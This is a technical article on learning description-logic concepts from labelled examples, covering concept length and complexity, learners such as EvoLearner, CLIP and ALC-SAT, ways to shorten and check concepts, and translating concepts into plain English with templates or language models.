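Data sets differ greatly in how many individuals a concept can tell apart. Funk and colleagues sped up their program by merging bisimilar individuals, which no concept can tell apart. In ALC without data values, the 6,812 individuals in Hepatitis collapsed into just 9, so even a very long concept can't make fine distinctions. With data values, 3,720 remained. On Lymphography, all 148 patients remained distinct even in plain ALC. A perfect concept would therefore exist for these patients even if their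 diagnoses were random, so its existence is not evidence that there is a pattern to learn.

The optimal-fit algorithm from the same paper uses all this freedom to fit as many training examples as any concept can. On Premier League, its concepts had an average size of 23 and a held-out F1 of 1.00. On Carcinogenesis, the average size was 4,716 and the F1 was 0.56. On Hepatitis, they were 53,270 and 0.53. The last two F1 scores are below those of ⊤. DL-FOIL, a learner that assumes a perfect concept exists, did not finish on the benchmark problems, which Heindorf and colleagues attribute to the lack of perfect solutions of a reasonable length.

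Axioms and the open-world reading complicate the question of whether a separating concept exists. *Logical Separability of Labeled Data Examples under Ontologies* (2020) distinguishes two requirements for negative examples. *Weak* separation requires only that the knowledge base does not entail that they belong to the concept, while *strong* separation requires it to entail that they do not. For the uncle concept, Emil meets only the weak requirement, because he might have an unrecorded sibling with children. Under the closed-world assumption, a program can decide whether a separating concept exists in polynomial time. Jung and colleagues prove that this can take doubly exponential time for ALC with inverse roles when there are axioms, an open-world reading and a restricted vocabulary.

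Even the smallest separating concept can be enormous. *Quasilinear-time Computation of Generic Modal Witnesses for Behavioural Inequivalence* (2022) proves this for modal logic, which has the same expressive power as ALC. In some systems of linked states, every formula that distinguishes certain states is exponentially long. The following construction shows how this can happen. Take layers of three individuals, x, y and z, with links of a role r from each layer to the one below:

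- x has links to all three individuals below.
- y has links to the lower y and z.
- z has links to the lower x and z.

In the bottom layer, only x belongs to the name A and only y belongs to the name B. To separate x from y in a higher layer, a concept has to mention a link to the lower x. To separate x from z, it has to mention a link to the lower y. If X and Y are concepts that single out x and y in one layer, those for the next layer up are:

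- X′ = (∃r.X) ⊓ (∃r.Y)
- Y′ = ¬∃r.X

Each X′ contains a full copy of both earlier concepts, so the length grows by a factor of about 1.6 per layer. Ten layers above the bottom, the concept for x has 1,123 symbols, although the whole system has only 33 individuals. After 20 layers, the concept has about 139,000 symbols.

Two changes to the language would remove the problem. The first is to name each layer's concepts, so that each definition has at most seven symbols. The optimal-fit algorithm uses the same idea internally, storing each repeated sub-formula only once. The second is to allow counting, because x is the only individual in its layer with three links, so ≥3 r.⊤ singles it out with four symbols. So a concept can be long because the chosen logic has no short way to express a simple difference.

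It is hard to know whether a long concept could be shorter. Funk and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether any concept of at most a given size fits the examples is NP-complete, even with one positive and one negative example. No fast general method is therefore known, and probably none exists. Their proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to decide whether at most k numbers can be chosen so that each of several given lists contains at least one of them. They translate the lists into two individuals with many paths of r-links and s-links. If the numbers run from 1 to n, a concept with k + n + 2 nodes that separates the two individuals exists exactly when k numbers are enough.

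For the lists {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the numbers 1 and 2 are enough, and the corresponding concept has eight nodes:

∃r.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃s.∃r.∃r.A

Choosing a number replaces one r-link with two s-links, which adds one node. A program that could always find the smallest concept quickly could therefore also solve every hitting set problem quickly.

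## Keeping a concept short and checking what is lost

A user can often get a shorter concept than the learner first returned, even without a fast method for finding the shortest one. The easiest way is to change a setting and run the learner again. The other methods use a trained predictor, use a different kind of search, or shorten the finished formula.

### Raising the penalty or capping the size

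Lowering the weight on accuracy in EvoLearner's fitness formula makes each node count more against a concept, relative to accuracy. Heindorf and colleagues tried weights from 8,192 down to 1,024. On Carcinogenesis, one more correct classification offsets 30 extra nodes at the highest weight but only 3 at the lowest, yet F1 hardly changed.

Even the smallest of these weights penalizes length only slightly, by the equivalent of 0.001 in accuracy per node. CELOE's typical penalty of 0.05 per symbol would correspond to a weight of about 20. The tests didn't include weights of 500 or 100, which a user with overlong concepts could try. At such weights, the search may return a short concept that is hardly better than ⊤, as CELOE often did.

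A cap on depth limits length only loosely. At EvoLearner's limit of 17, a tree can still have 262,143 nodes. Even a cap of 4, the depth of the uncle definition, would allow up to 31 nodes. A tight cap can also lengthen a concept, for the same reason that a preference for shallow formulas can. Heindorf and colleagues also tried two selection methods in which concepts compete on size as well as fitness, but found no significant improvement.

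### Predicting the length first

A cap on length is more direct, but someone has to choose the number. CLIP, by Kouagou and colleagues, sets it with a neural network that predicts the length of the shortest solution from the examples. A search similar to CELOE's then discards every longer refinement. If the prediction is 5, the search keeps Person ⊓ ∃attendsSome.Talk, which has five symbols, and discards Person ⊓ ∀attendsSome.(Workshop ⊔ Conference), which has seven.

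Like NCES, the network trains on generated concepts with longer duplicates removed. For each example, it receives an embedding of 40 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. A GRU predicted best of the four types of network tested.

The table compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common length, which follows from the published counts. It also shows how CELOE and CLIP did on 100 generated problems per knowledge base, with a limit of two minutes each:

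| Knowledge base | Accuracy of predictor | Most common length | CELOE: F1, minutes | CLIP: F1, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.62, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.10 |
| Mutagenesis | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.81, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.07 |
| Semantic Bible | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.97, 0.47 | 0.98, 0.06 |
| Vicodi | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.25, 1.30 | 0.97, 0.16 |

CLIP was more than seven times faster than CELOE on all four datasets. Length prediction probably doesn't explain all of this speedup, because CLIP's refinement operator also skips a time-consuming check that CELOE's performs. On Semantic Bible, the predictor was right only about half the time, but CLIP was almost eight times faster.

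The problems were also easy in that CLIP's solutions averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 symbols. The longest training concepts had 11 symbols, the same as the uncle definition, and Kouagou and colleagues give no assurance for longer ones. If the predicted length is too low, the search cannot reach the right concept, however long it runs. A user who gets a poor score should therefore raise the cap by a few symbols and try again.

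Training the predictor takes three to six minutes per knowledge base. Kouagou and colleagues calculate that CLIP still saves time overall compared with CELOE if there are at least five problems to solve, but they leave out CLIP's own running time. Including it raises the minimum to six problems.

### Trying every size in turn

Bounded fitting looks for a concept of size 1, then size 2 and so on, so the first one it finds that fits all the examples is as small as possible. In 2025, Funk and colleagues implemented this for ALC in a program called ALC-SAT, which counts size in nodes.

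For each size, ALC-SAT translates the question into conditions on true-or-false variables and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them all. Some variables describe the formula, such as "node 3 carries the label ∃married". Others describe its members, such as "Carl belongs to the concept that starts at node 3". The conditions require that an individual belongs to a node labelled ⊓ exactly when that individual belongs to both nodes below it. They also require that every positive example belongs to the whole concept and no negative example does.

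On Carcinogenesis, which has 19,221 individuals and 133 concept names, these lists contain more than ten million conditions for names alone at size 4. Only 105 combinations of names occur, so treating each combination as a unit reduces the number to about 210,000.

When no perfect concept turns up, ALC-SAT asks for one of the current size that classifies at least one more example correctly than the best so far. If there is none, it moves to the next size. With Ben and Carl as the positive examples in the family of six, the best possible results are:

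| Nodes | A best concept | Members | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | Ben, Carl, Emil, Frank | 0.67 |
| 2 | no improvement | | 0.67 |
| 3 | ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent | Carl | 0.83 |
| 4 to 7 | no improvement | | 0.83 |
| 8 | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)) | Ben, Carl | 1.00 |

Ben differs from Emil only in his siblings, and Carl differs from Emil only in his marriage. A perfect concept therefore has to test both roles and exclude Frank and the women, which takes eight nodes.

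A table like this shows what each extra node gains. Here, five more nodes correct the classification of one person. The table does not show which eight-node concept is right. Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.¬Parent)) also has eight nodes and fits the examples perfectly, so the solver may return this wrong definition instead.

### What the guarantee promises

Bounded fitting comes with a guarantee about unseen individuals. The user chooses an error rate ε and a risk δ. Given enough examples, the returned concept will misclassify at most a share ε of new individuals, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. ten Cate and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows no faster than

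(1/ε) · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · log(size of the vocabulary) · size of the target concept

A simpler counting argument explains this. The Family data set has 18 concept names and four roles, so a node can carry one of 31 labels: the names, ∃ or ∀ with each role, and ⊤, ⊥, ¬, ⊓ and ⊔. There are at most 31⁸ concepts with eight nodes. A concept that misclassifies more than 10 percent of individuals fits m random examples with probability below 0.9ᵐ. With about 290 examples, the chance that any such concept of up to eight nodes fits them all is below 5 percent. For a target with 100 nodes, the same calculation requires about 3,300 examples.

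The guarantee is conservative, since learners found perfect definitions on Family with only 68 training examples. The guarantee also assumes that some concept classifies every individual correctly, which is not true of noisy data, and that new individuals come from the same population as the examples.

The guarantee depends on the size of the result, so a learner that chooses among perfectly fitting concepts in another way may not have it. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that learners that always return the most specific or the most general fitting EL concept have no such guarantee. In one of their examples, both positive individuals belong to A and have an r-link to a member of B. Bounded fitting returns A, while the most specific fitting concept is A ⊓ ∃r.B, which also requires the r-link, though the individuals may share it only by accident.

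### ALC-SAT against the other learners

Funk and colleagues compared four learners in 2025, with five minutes per round of ten-fold cross-validation. They restricted all of them to ALC, so none could use counting or data values. The table gives held-out accuracy with length in brackets. The baseline is the better of ⊤ and ⊥, calculated from the example counts for these data sets:

| Data set | Baseline | ALC-SAT | EvoLearner | CELOE | SPaCEL |
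|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.54 | 0.55 (6.4) | 0.53 (7.2) | 0.54 (3.8) | 0.54 (860) |
| Hepatitis | 0.59 | 0.58 (4.0) | 0.58 (3.2) | 0.41 (4.6) | no result |
| Lymphography | 0.55 | 0.80 (9.9) | 0.81 (19.6) | 0.82 (10.8) | 0.74 (164) |
| Mammographic | 0.54 | 0.77 (11.3) | 0.46 (1.7) | 0.46 (1.7) | 0.55 (178) |
| Mutagenesis | 0.69 | 0.81 (9.4) | 0.78 (3.5) | 0.56 (6.8) | 0.73 (85) |
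| NCTRER | 0.58 | 0.63 (11.7) | 0.60 (3.3) | 0.60 (3.9) | 0.46 (65) |

ALC-SAT succeeded most clearly on Mammographic, where it was the only learner well above the baseline. On Lymphography, it matched EvoLearner with a concept half as long. It learned almost nothing on Carcinogenesis and Hepatitis, and the lack of data values hurt its performance on Mutagenesis and NCTRER.

Funk and colleagues write that when ALC-SAT returns a longer concept than the others, no smaller one reaches the same accuracy. The search establishes this only for accuracy on the training examples, so a smaller concept could still do better on held-out ones.

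Time is the main limitation. In a separate test on 45 family problems with perfect solutions, SPaCEL solved more than ALC-SAT under short time limits, but ALC-SAT eventually solved all 45, while SPaCEL never solved five. Running time also rises steeply as the language gets richer. When Funk and colleagues ran their 2026 version up to size 8 on Hepatitis, it took 37 seconds in ALC, 16 minutes with data values, an hour with counting as well, and two and a half hours with inverse roles. Merging individuals that no concept distinguishes cut the ALC time to under two seconds but did not help with inverse roles.

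In all ten rounds of the five-minute tests of that version, the concepts had 6 nodes on Carcinogenesis, 5 on Hepatitis and 10 on Lymphography. The time limit, rather than the data, probably determined these sizes.

### Simplifying the finished concept

A user can also shorten a concept after learning. The safest way is to replace it with an equivalent one. The 13-symbol concept of an aunt, which remained after removing the redundant conditions from TDL's output, can be shortened further:

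1. Female ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Father) ⊔ (∃married.Brother) ⊔ (∃hasSibling.Mother)) has 13 symbols.
2. "Has a sibling who is a father, or has a sibling who is a mother" means the same as "has a sibling who is a father or a mother". This gives Female ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.(Father ⊔ Mother)) ⊔ (∃married.Brother)), with 11 symbols.
3. If the TBox defines a parent as a father or a mother, the concept becomes Female ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.Brother)), with 9 symbols.

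Step 2 is valid in every knowledge base, and step 3 is valid as long as the axiom stays in the TBox. A weaker test checks only whether two formulas currently have the same members, as CLIP's generator does when it removes duplicates. In the family of six, ∀hasSibling.Female and Male would pass this test even though they are not equivalent. Checking strict equivalence requires a reasoner, which can be slow on long formulas.

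Replacing a concept with an equivalent one cannot shorten it if every part affects the classification, as in a long list of descriptions that each cover a different molecule. The user then has to drop parts and accept some errors. Outside a "not", removing a branch joined with "or" can only turn a yes into a no, while removing a condition joined with "and" can only turn a no into a yes. EvoLearner's concept for Carcinogenesis is a union of four conditions, so deleting the odd condition about undamaged chromosomes could make it miss carcinogens but could not cause new false alarms.

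After each cut, the user has to test the remaining parts again, because two parts that cover the same individuals may each look redundant until the other is removed.

### Adding a name

If a sub-formula appears several times, a new name can replace it. With SiblingOfParent ≡ ∃hasSibling.Parent in the TBox, the uncle definition becomes

Male ⊓ (SiblingOfParent ⊔ ∃married.SiblingOfParent)

This has 7 symbols instead of 11. But a reader who doesn't know the new name also has to read its definition, which adds 5 symbols, so the total rises to 12. In general, naming a sub-formula of ℓ symbols that occurs k times saves

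(k − 1) · (ℓ − 1) − 3

symbols in total. Here the result is −1. The name would pay off with a third occurrence, or if readers already knew it or needed it for other concepts too. Taken to the extreme, the name Uncle would reduce the concept to one symbol and move all 11 into the definition.

New names also affect the search. In the 2026 experiments, Funk and colleagues turned numeric conditions into names such as "weight of at least three tons". On Suramin, adding 1,000 thresholds increased training accuracy from 0.82 to 0.94 and running time from 10 to 17 seconds. On Mutagenesis, adding 20 thresholds cut running time from 13 to 0.3 seconds because it made a short, perfect concept possible.

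Creating a name for every value in the data can void the learning guarantee, because the vocabulary grows with the data and even a concept with few nodes can fit the examples by chance. Funk and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on either the number of possible values, as with days of the week, or the number of links per individual restores the guarantee.

### Checking a shorter concept

Whichever remedy produced the shorter concept, the same check applies:

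1. Set some examples aside before learning.
2. Calculate the scores of ⊤ and ⊥ on these held-out examples.
3. Compare the accuracy and length of the old and new concepts, using the same counting rule for both.
4. List the individuals whose classification changed and look for what they have in common.

A user who tries many cuts to a concept and keeps the one with the best held-out score has in effect trained on the held-out examples. The final score then has to come from a third set of examples.

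Suppose the family of six provides the training examples and six other people are held out. In the held-out group, Greta and her husband Ivan have a daughter, Jana. Greta's brother Hugo is single. Karl and Leo are brothers without wives or children. Hugo is the only uncle in this group.

| Concept | Symbols | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle definition | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
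| Without Male | 9 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Dora |
| Without the marriage branch | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Carl |
| Without the sibling branch | 7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Ben, Hugo |
| Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.¬Parent)) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Karl, Leo |
| ⊤ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | |
| ⊥ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | |

The five-symbol concept, which omits the marriage branch, classifies all six held-out people correctly, but none of them is an uncle by marriage, so the held-out score can't show whether that branch is needed. Carl's changed classification shows that the shorter concept would miss every uncle by marriage who has no sibling with children. Removing the sibling branch instead gives a held-out accuracy of 0.83, the same as ⊥, which classifies no one as an uncle.

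The shortest concept that fits the training examples is the one with 10 symbols, and it wrongly accepts Karl and Leo. The 11-symbol definition is the shortest in the table that is right about all twelve people. Neither is necessarily the easiest to read. The same definition can also take the form

(Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (Male ⊓ ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)

This version has 13 symbols and repeats Male, but each half fully describes one kind of uncle. Some readers may therefore find it clearer, though only a test with readers could confirm this.

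## Putting a concept into ordinary language

Someone who has never seen the signs ⊓ and ∀ cannot read even a short concept. *Verbalisation* translates the formula into ordinary language. A program can do this with fixed rules, which tend to produce stiff sentences, or with a language model, which writes fluently but sometimes changes the meaning. Either method can produce an ambiguous sentence, because English has no brackets to show which parts of the formula belong together.

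### One template for each constructor

A rule-based program works through the formula's tree from the leaves upwards. For each constructor it has a template, with gaps for the parts below:

| Part of the formula | Template |
|---|---|
| Parent | is a parent |
| ¬C | is not someone who [C] |
| C ⊓ D | [C] and [D] |
| C ⊔ D | [C] or [D] |
| ∃hasSibling.C | has a sibling who [C] |
| ∀hasSibling.C | has only siblings who [C] |
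| ≥2 hasSibling.C | has at least two siblings who [C] |

For the uncle definition, Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)), the steps are:

1. Male becomes "is male", and Parent becomes "is a parent".
2. ∃hasSibling.Parent becomes "has a sibling who is a parent".
3. ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent becomes "is married to someone who has a sibling who is a parent".
4. The program joins the results of steps 2 and 3 with "or", then puts "is male and" in front.

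The result is "is male and has a sibling who is a parent or is married to someone who has a sibling who is a parent". This includes every part of the formula, but a reader could think it also covers a woman whose husband has a sister with children. A second pass therefore merges repeated phrases and chooses the word order. If it turns Male into a noun and moves it to the front, the sentence becomes "a man who either has a sibling who is a parent or is married to someone who does". The words "a man who either" show, as the brackets did in the formula, that both alternatives apply only to men.

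Merging phrases leaves logically redundant conditions in place. Vinu and Kumar (2015), in *Ontology Verbalization using Semantic-Refinement*, give the example of a knowledge base in which a cat owner is a person who has an animal as a pet and has a cat as a pet. A literal translation states both conditions, even if they are grouped into one sentence. They instead simplify the formula before translating it. Since all cats are animals, the condition about cats implies the one about animals, and "having at least one cat as pet" is enough.

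The templates also need a lexicon. *Towards Self-explanatory Ontology Visualization with Contextual Verbalization* (Liepiņš, Bojārs and colleagues, 2016) uses a program that translates axioms into Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English with a formal meaning. The lexicon records that the passive of "teaches" uses "taught" and that MandatoryCourse is two words. A program can generate most such entries automatically if the names are English words and follow a consistent pattern.

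A program can translate controlled English back into logic by rule. According to Vinu and Kumar, this lets one check formally that a sentence is unambiguous, but the English text is often an unordered collection of sentences that is hard to follow.

Ngonga Ngomo, Moussallem and Bühmann introduced another verbaliser, LD2NL, in 2019. Demir and colleagues applied it to a concept of an aunt that their learner TDL had found. The output is one 80-word sentence that includes the phrase "a female that has not as sibling has as child a person". This probably stands for Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.Person, a woman none of whose siblings has a child. Elsewhere in the sentence, the version without "not" correctly reads "has as sibling something that has as child a person", so LD2NL seems to have dropped "something that" when it negated the phrase. Rules do not prevent such an error, but they make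 it predictable and easy to correct once someone has noticed it.

### What a language model receives

Demir and colleagues' code, built on the Ontolearn library, can also send the formula to a language model. A fixed prompt instructs the model to "translate this description logic concept into English sentences", be concise and give no explanations. The model in their example, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, receives only the formula. LD2NL also receives the knowledge base and is at least ten times faster than the language model.

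Demir and colleagues print three of the model's translations of the aunt concept, but not the exact formula behind them. All three are easier to read than LD2NL's sentence, but their meanings differ. A woman who has children, whose only sibling is a mother, and whose husband has no siblings fits the first two translations but not the third, which requires her to have no children. The second also mentions an individual called F5M66, who appears in neither of the others. If all three translate the same formula, at most one is right.

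Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, used ChatGPT to translate concepts that describe which questions a question-answering system gets right. One of these concepts is

∃hasEntityAnswer.(album ⊔ ∃copyrightStatusAsCreator.⊤ ⊔ profession ⊔ ∃locatedInAdministrativeTerritorialEntity.¬country ⊔ ∃manifestationOf.⊤) ⊔ ∃hasBooleanAnswer.⊤

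ChatGPT turned it into a list with two items, one for answers that are things and one for yes-or-no answers. The layout shows the main "or" clearly, but two of the conditions changed. The role manifestationOf became "something that has a type or form", so people in a later test ignored the facts labelled "manifestation of", which were the ones that mattered. The fourth condition covers answers located in an area that is not a country, such as a building in a city. ChatGPT translated this as "a location that's not a country", which describes the city instead of the building.

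In a second concept, ChatGPT explained ¬agent as "not a person or entity with intent". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge from outside the knowledge base. The formula excludes whatever the knowledge base classifies as an agent, which may differ from what the English word suggests. If the prompt included the knowledge base's own definition of each name, the model would need to rely less on background knowledge.

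### A carcinogenicity concept in one sentence

In their paper on ROCES, Kouagou and colleagues quote a concept that DL-Learner found for carcinogenic compounds. It has the form N ⊓ (H ⊔ T ⊓ B), where each letter stands for one condition:

| Letter | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N | ¬∃hasAtom.(Nitrogen-35 ⊔ Phosphorus-60 ⊔ Phosphorus-61 ⊔ Titanium-134) | the compound has none of these four types of atom |
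| H | ≥3 hasStructure.(Halide ⊓ ¬Halide10) | it has at least three halide structures, not counting Halide10 |
| T | ∃amesTestPositive.{True} | its Ames test, a laboratory test for mutations, is positive |
| B | ≥5 hasBond.(¬Bond-7) | it has at least five bonds that are not of type 7 |

Written out in full, the formula has 28 symbols, while Kouagou and colleagues' English version is one sentence of 54 words, so translation has not made the concept shorter. The sentence joins the four conditions as "N and H or T and B", which has four possible meanings. Two imaginary compounds are enough to distinguish them. The first has none of the excluded atoms, three halide structures, a negative Ames test and only four bonds. The second has a Titanium-134 atom, no halide structures, a positive Ames test and ten bonds, none of type 7.

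| Grouping | First compound | Second compound |
|---|---|---|
| N and (H or (T and B)) | yes | no |
| N and (H or T) and B | no | no |
| (N and H) or (T and B) | yes | yes |
| ((N and H) or T) and B | no | yes |

The brackets in the formula rule out the last two groupings. There are none around "T and B", but ⊓ conventionally binds more tightly than ⊔, which leaves the first grouping. A reader of the English sentence has no brackets and no such convention to go by.

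The sentence also begins with the claim that a compound "is carcinogenic if and only if" it meets the conditions. This is true of how the program classifies the compound, but not of whether the compound actually causes cancer. A single harmless compound that meets the conditions, or a single carcinogen that does not, would make the claim false, and concept learners make many such errors on this data set. The best accuracy in Heindorf and colleagues' comparison was 0.64.

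A short list repairs both problems:

The program classifies a compound as carcinogenic if both of these conditions hold:

1. It contains no atom of type Nitrogen-35, Phosphorus-60, Phosphorus-61 or Titanium-134.
2. At least one of the following is true:
   - It has at least three halide structures that are not of type Halide10.
   - Its Ames test is positive and it has at least five bonds that are not of type 7.

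The indentation fixes the grouping, and "the program classifies" limits the claim to what the formula determines. The list has 63 words, nine more than the sentence, so any gain in clarity comes from its layout. The words "of type" prevent readers from mistaking Nitrogen-35 for an isotope like carbon-14. The numbers must be codes for kinds of atom in this data set, because titanium atoms have a mass of about 48 and Titanium-134 therefore cannot be an isotope. The list still lacks definitions of the codes.

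### Easy and opaque names

Two of EvoLearner's concepts from earlier sections show how much depends on the names. The first describes goalkeepers:

Player ⊓ ∃has_action.(shots_on_target_conceded ≥ 2)

Assuming an "action" is a player's record for one match, this means "a player who conceded at least two shots on target in some match". Anyone who follows football can see why this describes goalkeepers, and also that it misses a goalkeeper who never faced two shots on target in a match.

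The second concept is for carcinogenic compounds:

(drosophila_slrl = true) ⊔ (amesTestPositive = true) ⊔ (≥4 hasStructure.Halide) ⊔ (chromaberr = false)

Its structure is simpler than that of the uncle definition, with four alternatives and no nesting. But a template would produce "drosophila slrl is true" and "chromaberr is false", which few people outside toxicology could interpret. Shortening the formula would not help. It needs a lexicon, written by someone who knows the data. The first name probably refers to a test for lethal mutations in fruit flies, and the last to chromosome aberrations, or damaged chromosomes. With these entries, the translation becomes:

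The program classifies a compound as carcinogenic if at least one of the following is true:

- It tested positive for lethal mutations in fruit flies.
- Its Ames test was positive.
- It has at least four halide structures.
- It tested negative for chromosome damage.

Only now can a non-specialist notice how odd the last condition is. The abbreviation had hidden a possible fault in the classifier.

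The word "tested" is also needed because, in Kouagou and colleagues' definition, a condition such as chromaberr = false holds only if the knowledge base contains the value "false". An untested compound does not meet this condition. The more natural phrase "has no known chromosome damage" would include every untested compound. It would be a correct translation of ¬(chromaberr = true) under the closed-world assumption.

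### Nested conditions, "only" and "not"

Translations of small formulas can go wrong as well. The next table uses the family of six from the first section, where Anna, Ben and Dora are siblings, Anna and Frank are Emil's parents, and Carl is Dora's husband. It compares the members of each formula with the people who fit a faulty translation:

| Error | Formula | Members | Faulty translation | Who fits it |
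|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)) | Ben, Carl | has a sibling who is a parent, or is married to someone who does | Ben, Carl, Dora |
| Lost nesting | ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent | Carl | is married and has a sibling who is a parent | Dora |
| Moved "not" | ¬∃hasSibling.Parent | Anna, Carl, Emil, Frank | has a sibling who is not a parent | Anna, Ben, Dora |
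| Misleading "only" | ∀hasSibling.Female | Ben, Carl, Emil, Frank | has siblings, all of them sisters | Ben |
| Split condition | ∃hasSibling.(Female ⊓ Parent) | Ben, Dora | has a sister and has a sibling who is a parent | Ben, Dora |

Nested uses of "some" are hard to translate because the English sentence has to make clear whose sibling is meant. In the second row, it is the spouse's sibling, but the faulty translation refers to a sibling of the person being classified. "Is married to someone who has a sibling who is a parent" is clumsy but correct. A noun such as "brother-in-law" would be shorter, but it can refer to several different relationships.

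Even a literal translation of a formula with "only" misleads, because "has only sisters" suggests at least one sister, which the formula does not require. In *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (2009), readers made the same assumption about "nothing but presents". One remedy is to state what the formula excludes. *Evaluating Automatic Difficulty Estimation of Logic Formalization Exercises* (2022) explains ∀ParentOf.Female as the set of people who have no sons. Likewise, ∀hasSibling.Female can become "has no brothers", which clearly covers someone with no siblings.

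Liepiņš and colleagues' verbaliser avoids "only" in a similar way. It produces "Everything that teaches a mandatory course is a professor" rather than saying that only professors teach one. *Redundancy-free Verbalization of Individuals for Ontology Validation* (2016) instead defines a separate constructor for "only, and at least one", equivalent to (∃r.C) ⊓ (∀r.C). "Has only sisters" is a good translation of that concept, which in the family contains just Ben.

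A "not" can apply to a whole condition or to one word in it. In the third row, "has no sibling who is a parent" keeps the "not" in the right place. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), language models do not always correctly identify which part of a sentence a negation applies to, even with examples in the prompt.

### Translating the sentence back

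Someone who can read the formula can compare it with the sentence directly. For everyone else, and for large numbers of concepts, there is a mechanical check:

1. Give the sentence and the list of available names to a second translator, without the formula. This can be another language model, a person or, for controlled English, a parser.
2. Ask a reasoner whether the resulting formula is equivalent to the original.
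3. If they are not equivalent, or the reasoner takes too long, retrieve the members of both formulas under the same closed-world reading.
4. Examine every individual that belongs to only one of them.

In the first row of the table, step 4 would turn up Dora, which suggests that the translation has lost the condition Male. Step 4 would also expose the next three errors, but not the last one. Ben and Dora fit both versions because their sister Anna is a parent. The difference would show only for someone with a childless sister and a brother who has children. The reasoner in step 2 would find this error, as would a test with an invented person who has such siblings.

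*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) uses the same round trip to test language models. One model translates a formula into English and back, and a theorem prover compares the two formulas. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) start from English. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English and into logic again. The English drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original rule when the two formulas disagreed as when they agreed, as measured by a separate model. The researchers treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. This is a good reason to use a different model to translate back.

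The check can also raise false alarms. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested a round trip from logic to English and back with small language models of up to about seven billion parameters. On two sets of mostly simple sentences, 90 and 94 percent of the correct formulas came back with the same meaning, but fewer than 1 percent did on a set of formulas with seven to ten predicates. Current large models should do better, but the carcinogenicity concept from DL-Learner contains eleven different names, so a failed round trip may only mean that translating the English back into logic was too hard. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a similar observation that an early code model translated formal statements into English far more reliably than the reverse.

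A simpler check is to show a model both the formula and the sentence and ask whether they match. In a comparison that *claimcheck* describes, this check had an F1 of 0.85 for judging translations of mathematics, against 0.65 for the round trip. But it also becomes less reliable as formulas get longer. The best of Clark and Katz's small models rejected 98 percent of formulas with a deliberate error on the two simpler sets, but only half on the set with long formulas.

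Clark and Katz's own program reaches its verdict with a hand-written grammar and a solver rather than a language model. The grammar derives the possible logical readings of an English sentence, and the solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The program made no errors on the deliberately altered formulas, but it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the correct formulas in one set. The tests concerned translation from English into first-order logic, but the comparison works just as well for a sentence that a verbaliser has written.

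However, the program accepts a sentence if at least one of its readings fits. It would therefore probably accept "N and H or T and B" if it could parse the whole sentence. A verbaliser could require every reading to fit, but it would then probably reject many good sentences, because the grammar also produces readings that hardly any speaker would intend. For example, the grammar allows "some A is not P" to mean "no A is P".

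Translating the text back into a formula and comparing it with the original does not catch every fault. "Chromaberr is false" translates back perfectly, even if the reader doesn't know what it means. The comparison can also miss an invented cause. If a model writes that a compound is carcinogenic because it contains halides, a second translator will probably drop the "because", which description logic cannot express, and return the original formula. The learner found only that the condition helps to separate the examples. A positive Ames test, for instance, is evidence that a compound may be carcinogenic, but it cannot make the compound carcinogenic. Someone therefore has to search the text for words such as "because", "causes" and "leads to", and remove them unless evidence from outside the classifier supports the causal claim.

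## Testing whether non-experts understand a concept

A sentence can translate back into the right formula and still confuse its intended readers. Finding out requires giving it to people without training in logic and seeing what they can do with it, but researchers rarely do this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers that present temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about time, as a way to make systems interpretable. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone but their own authors.

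Concept-learning research also tends to assume, without testing, that people can understand the concepts it produces. In *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, Sarker and Hitzler (2018) built their learner ECII around clauses of the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ), "a B that is none of the following", because they thought people could easily understand them. Their experiments measured only runtime and accuracy. A single clause may well be easy to understand, but with the default settings ECII can join three clauses under each of three roles, producing a concept of up to 70 symbols.

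### Four measures of understanding

Studies use the word "understand" for quite different things. The table shows four possible questions about the uncle definition, "a man who either has a sibling who is a parent or is married to someone who does":

| Measure | Question to the reader | What a good result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nils is a single man whose brother has a daughter. Does the program accept him? | The reader can apply the rule to a new person |
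| Error detection | The program accepted Dora, a woman whose sister has a son. Does this follow from the rule? | The reader notices a decision that breaks the rule |
| Questions about the rule | Can the program accept a man without siblings? | The reader knows what the rule covers in general |
| Rating | How clear is this description, from 1 to 7? | The reader feels that it is clear |

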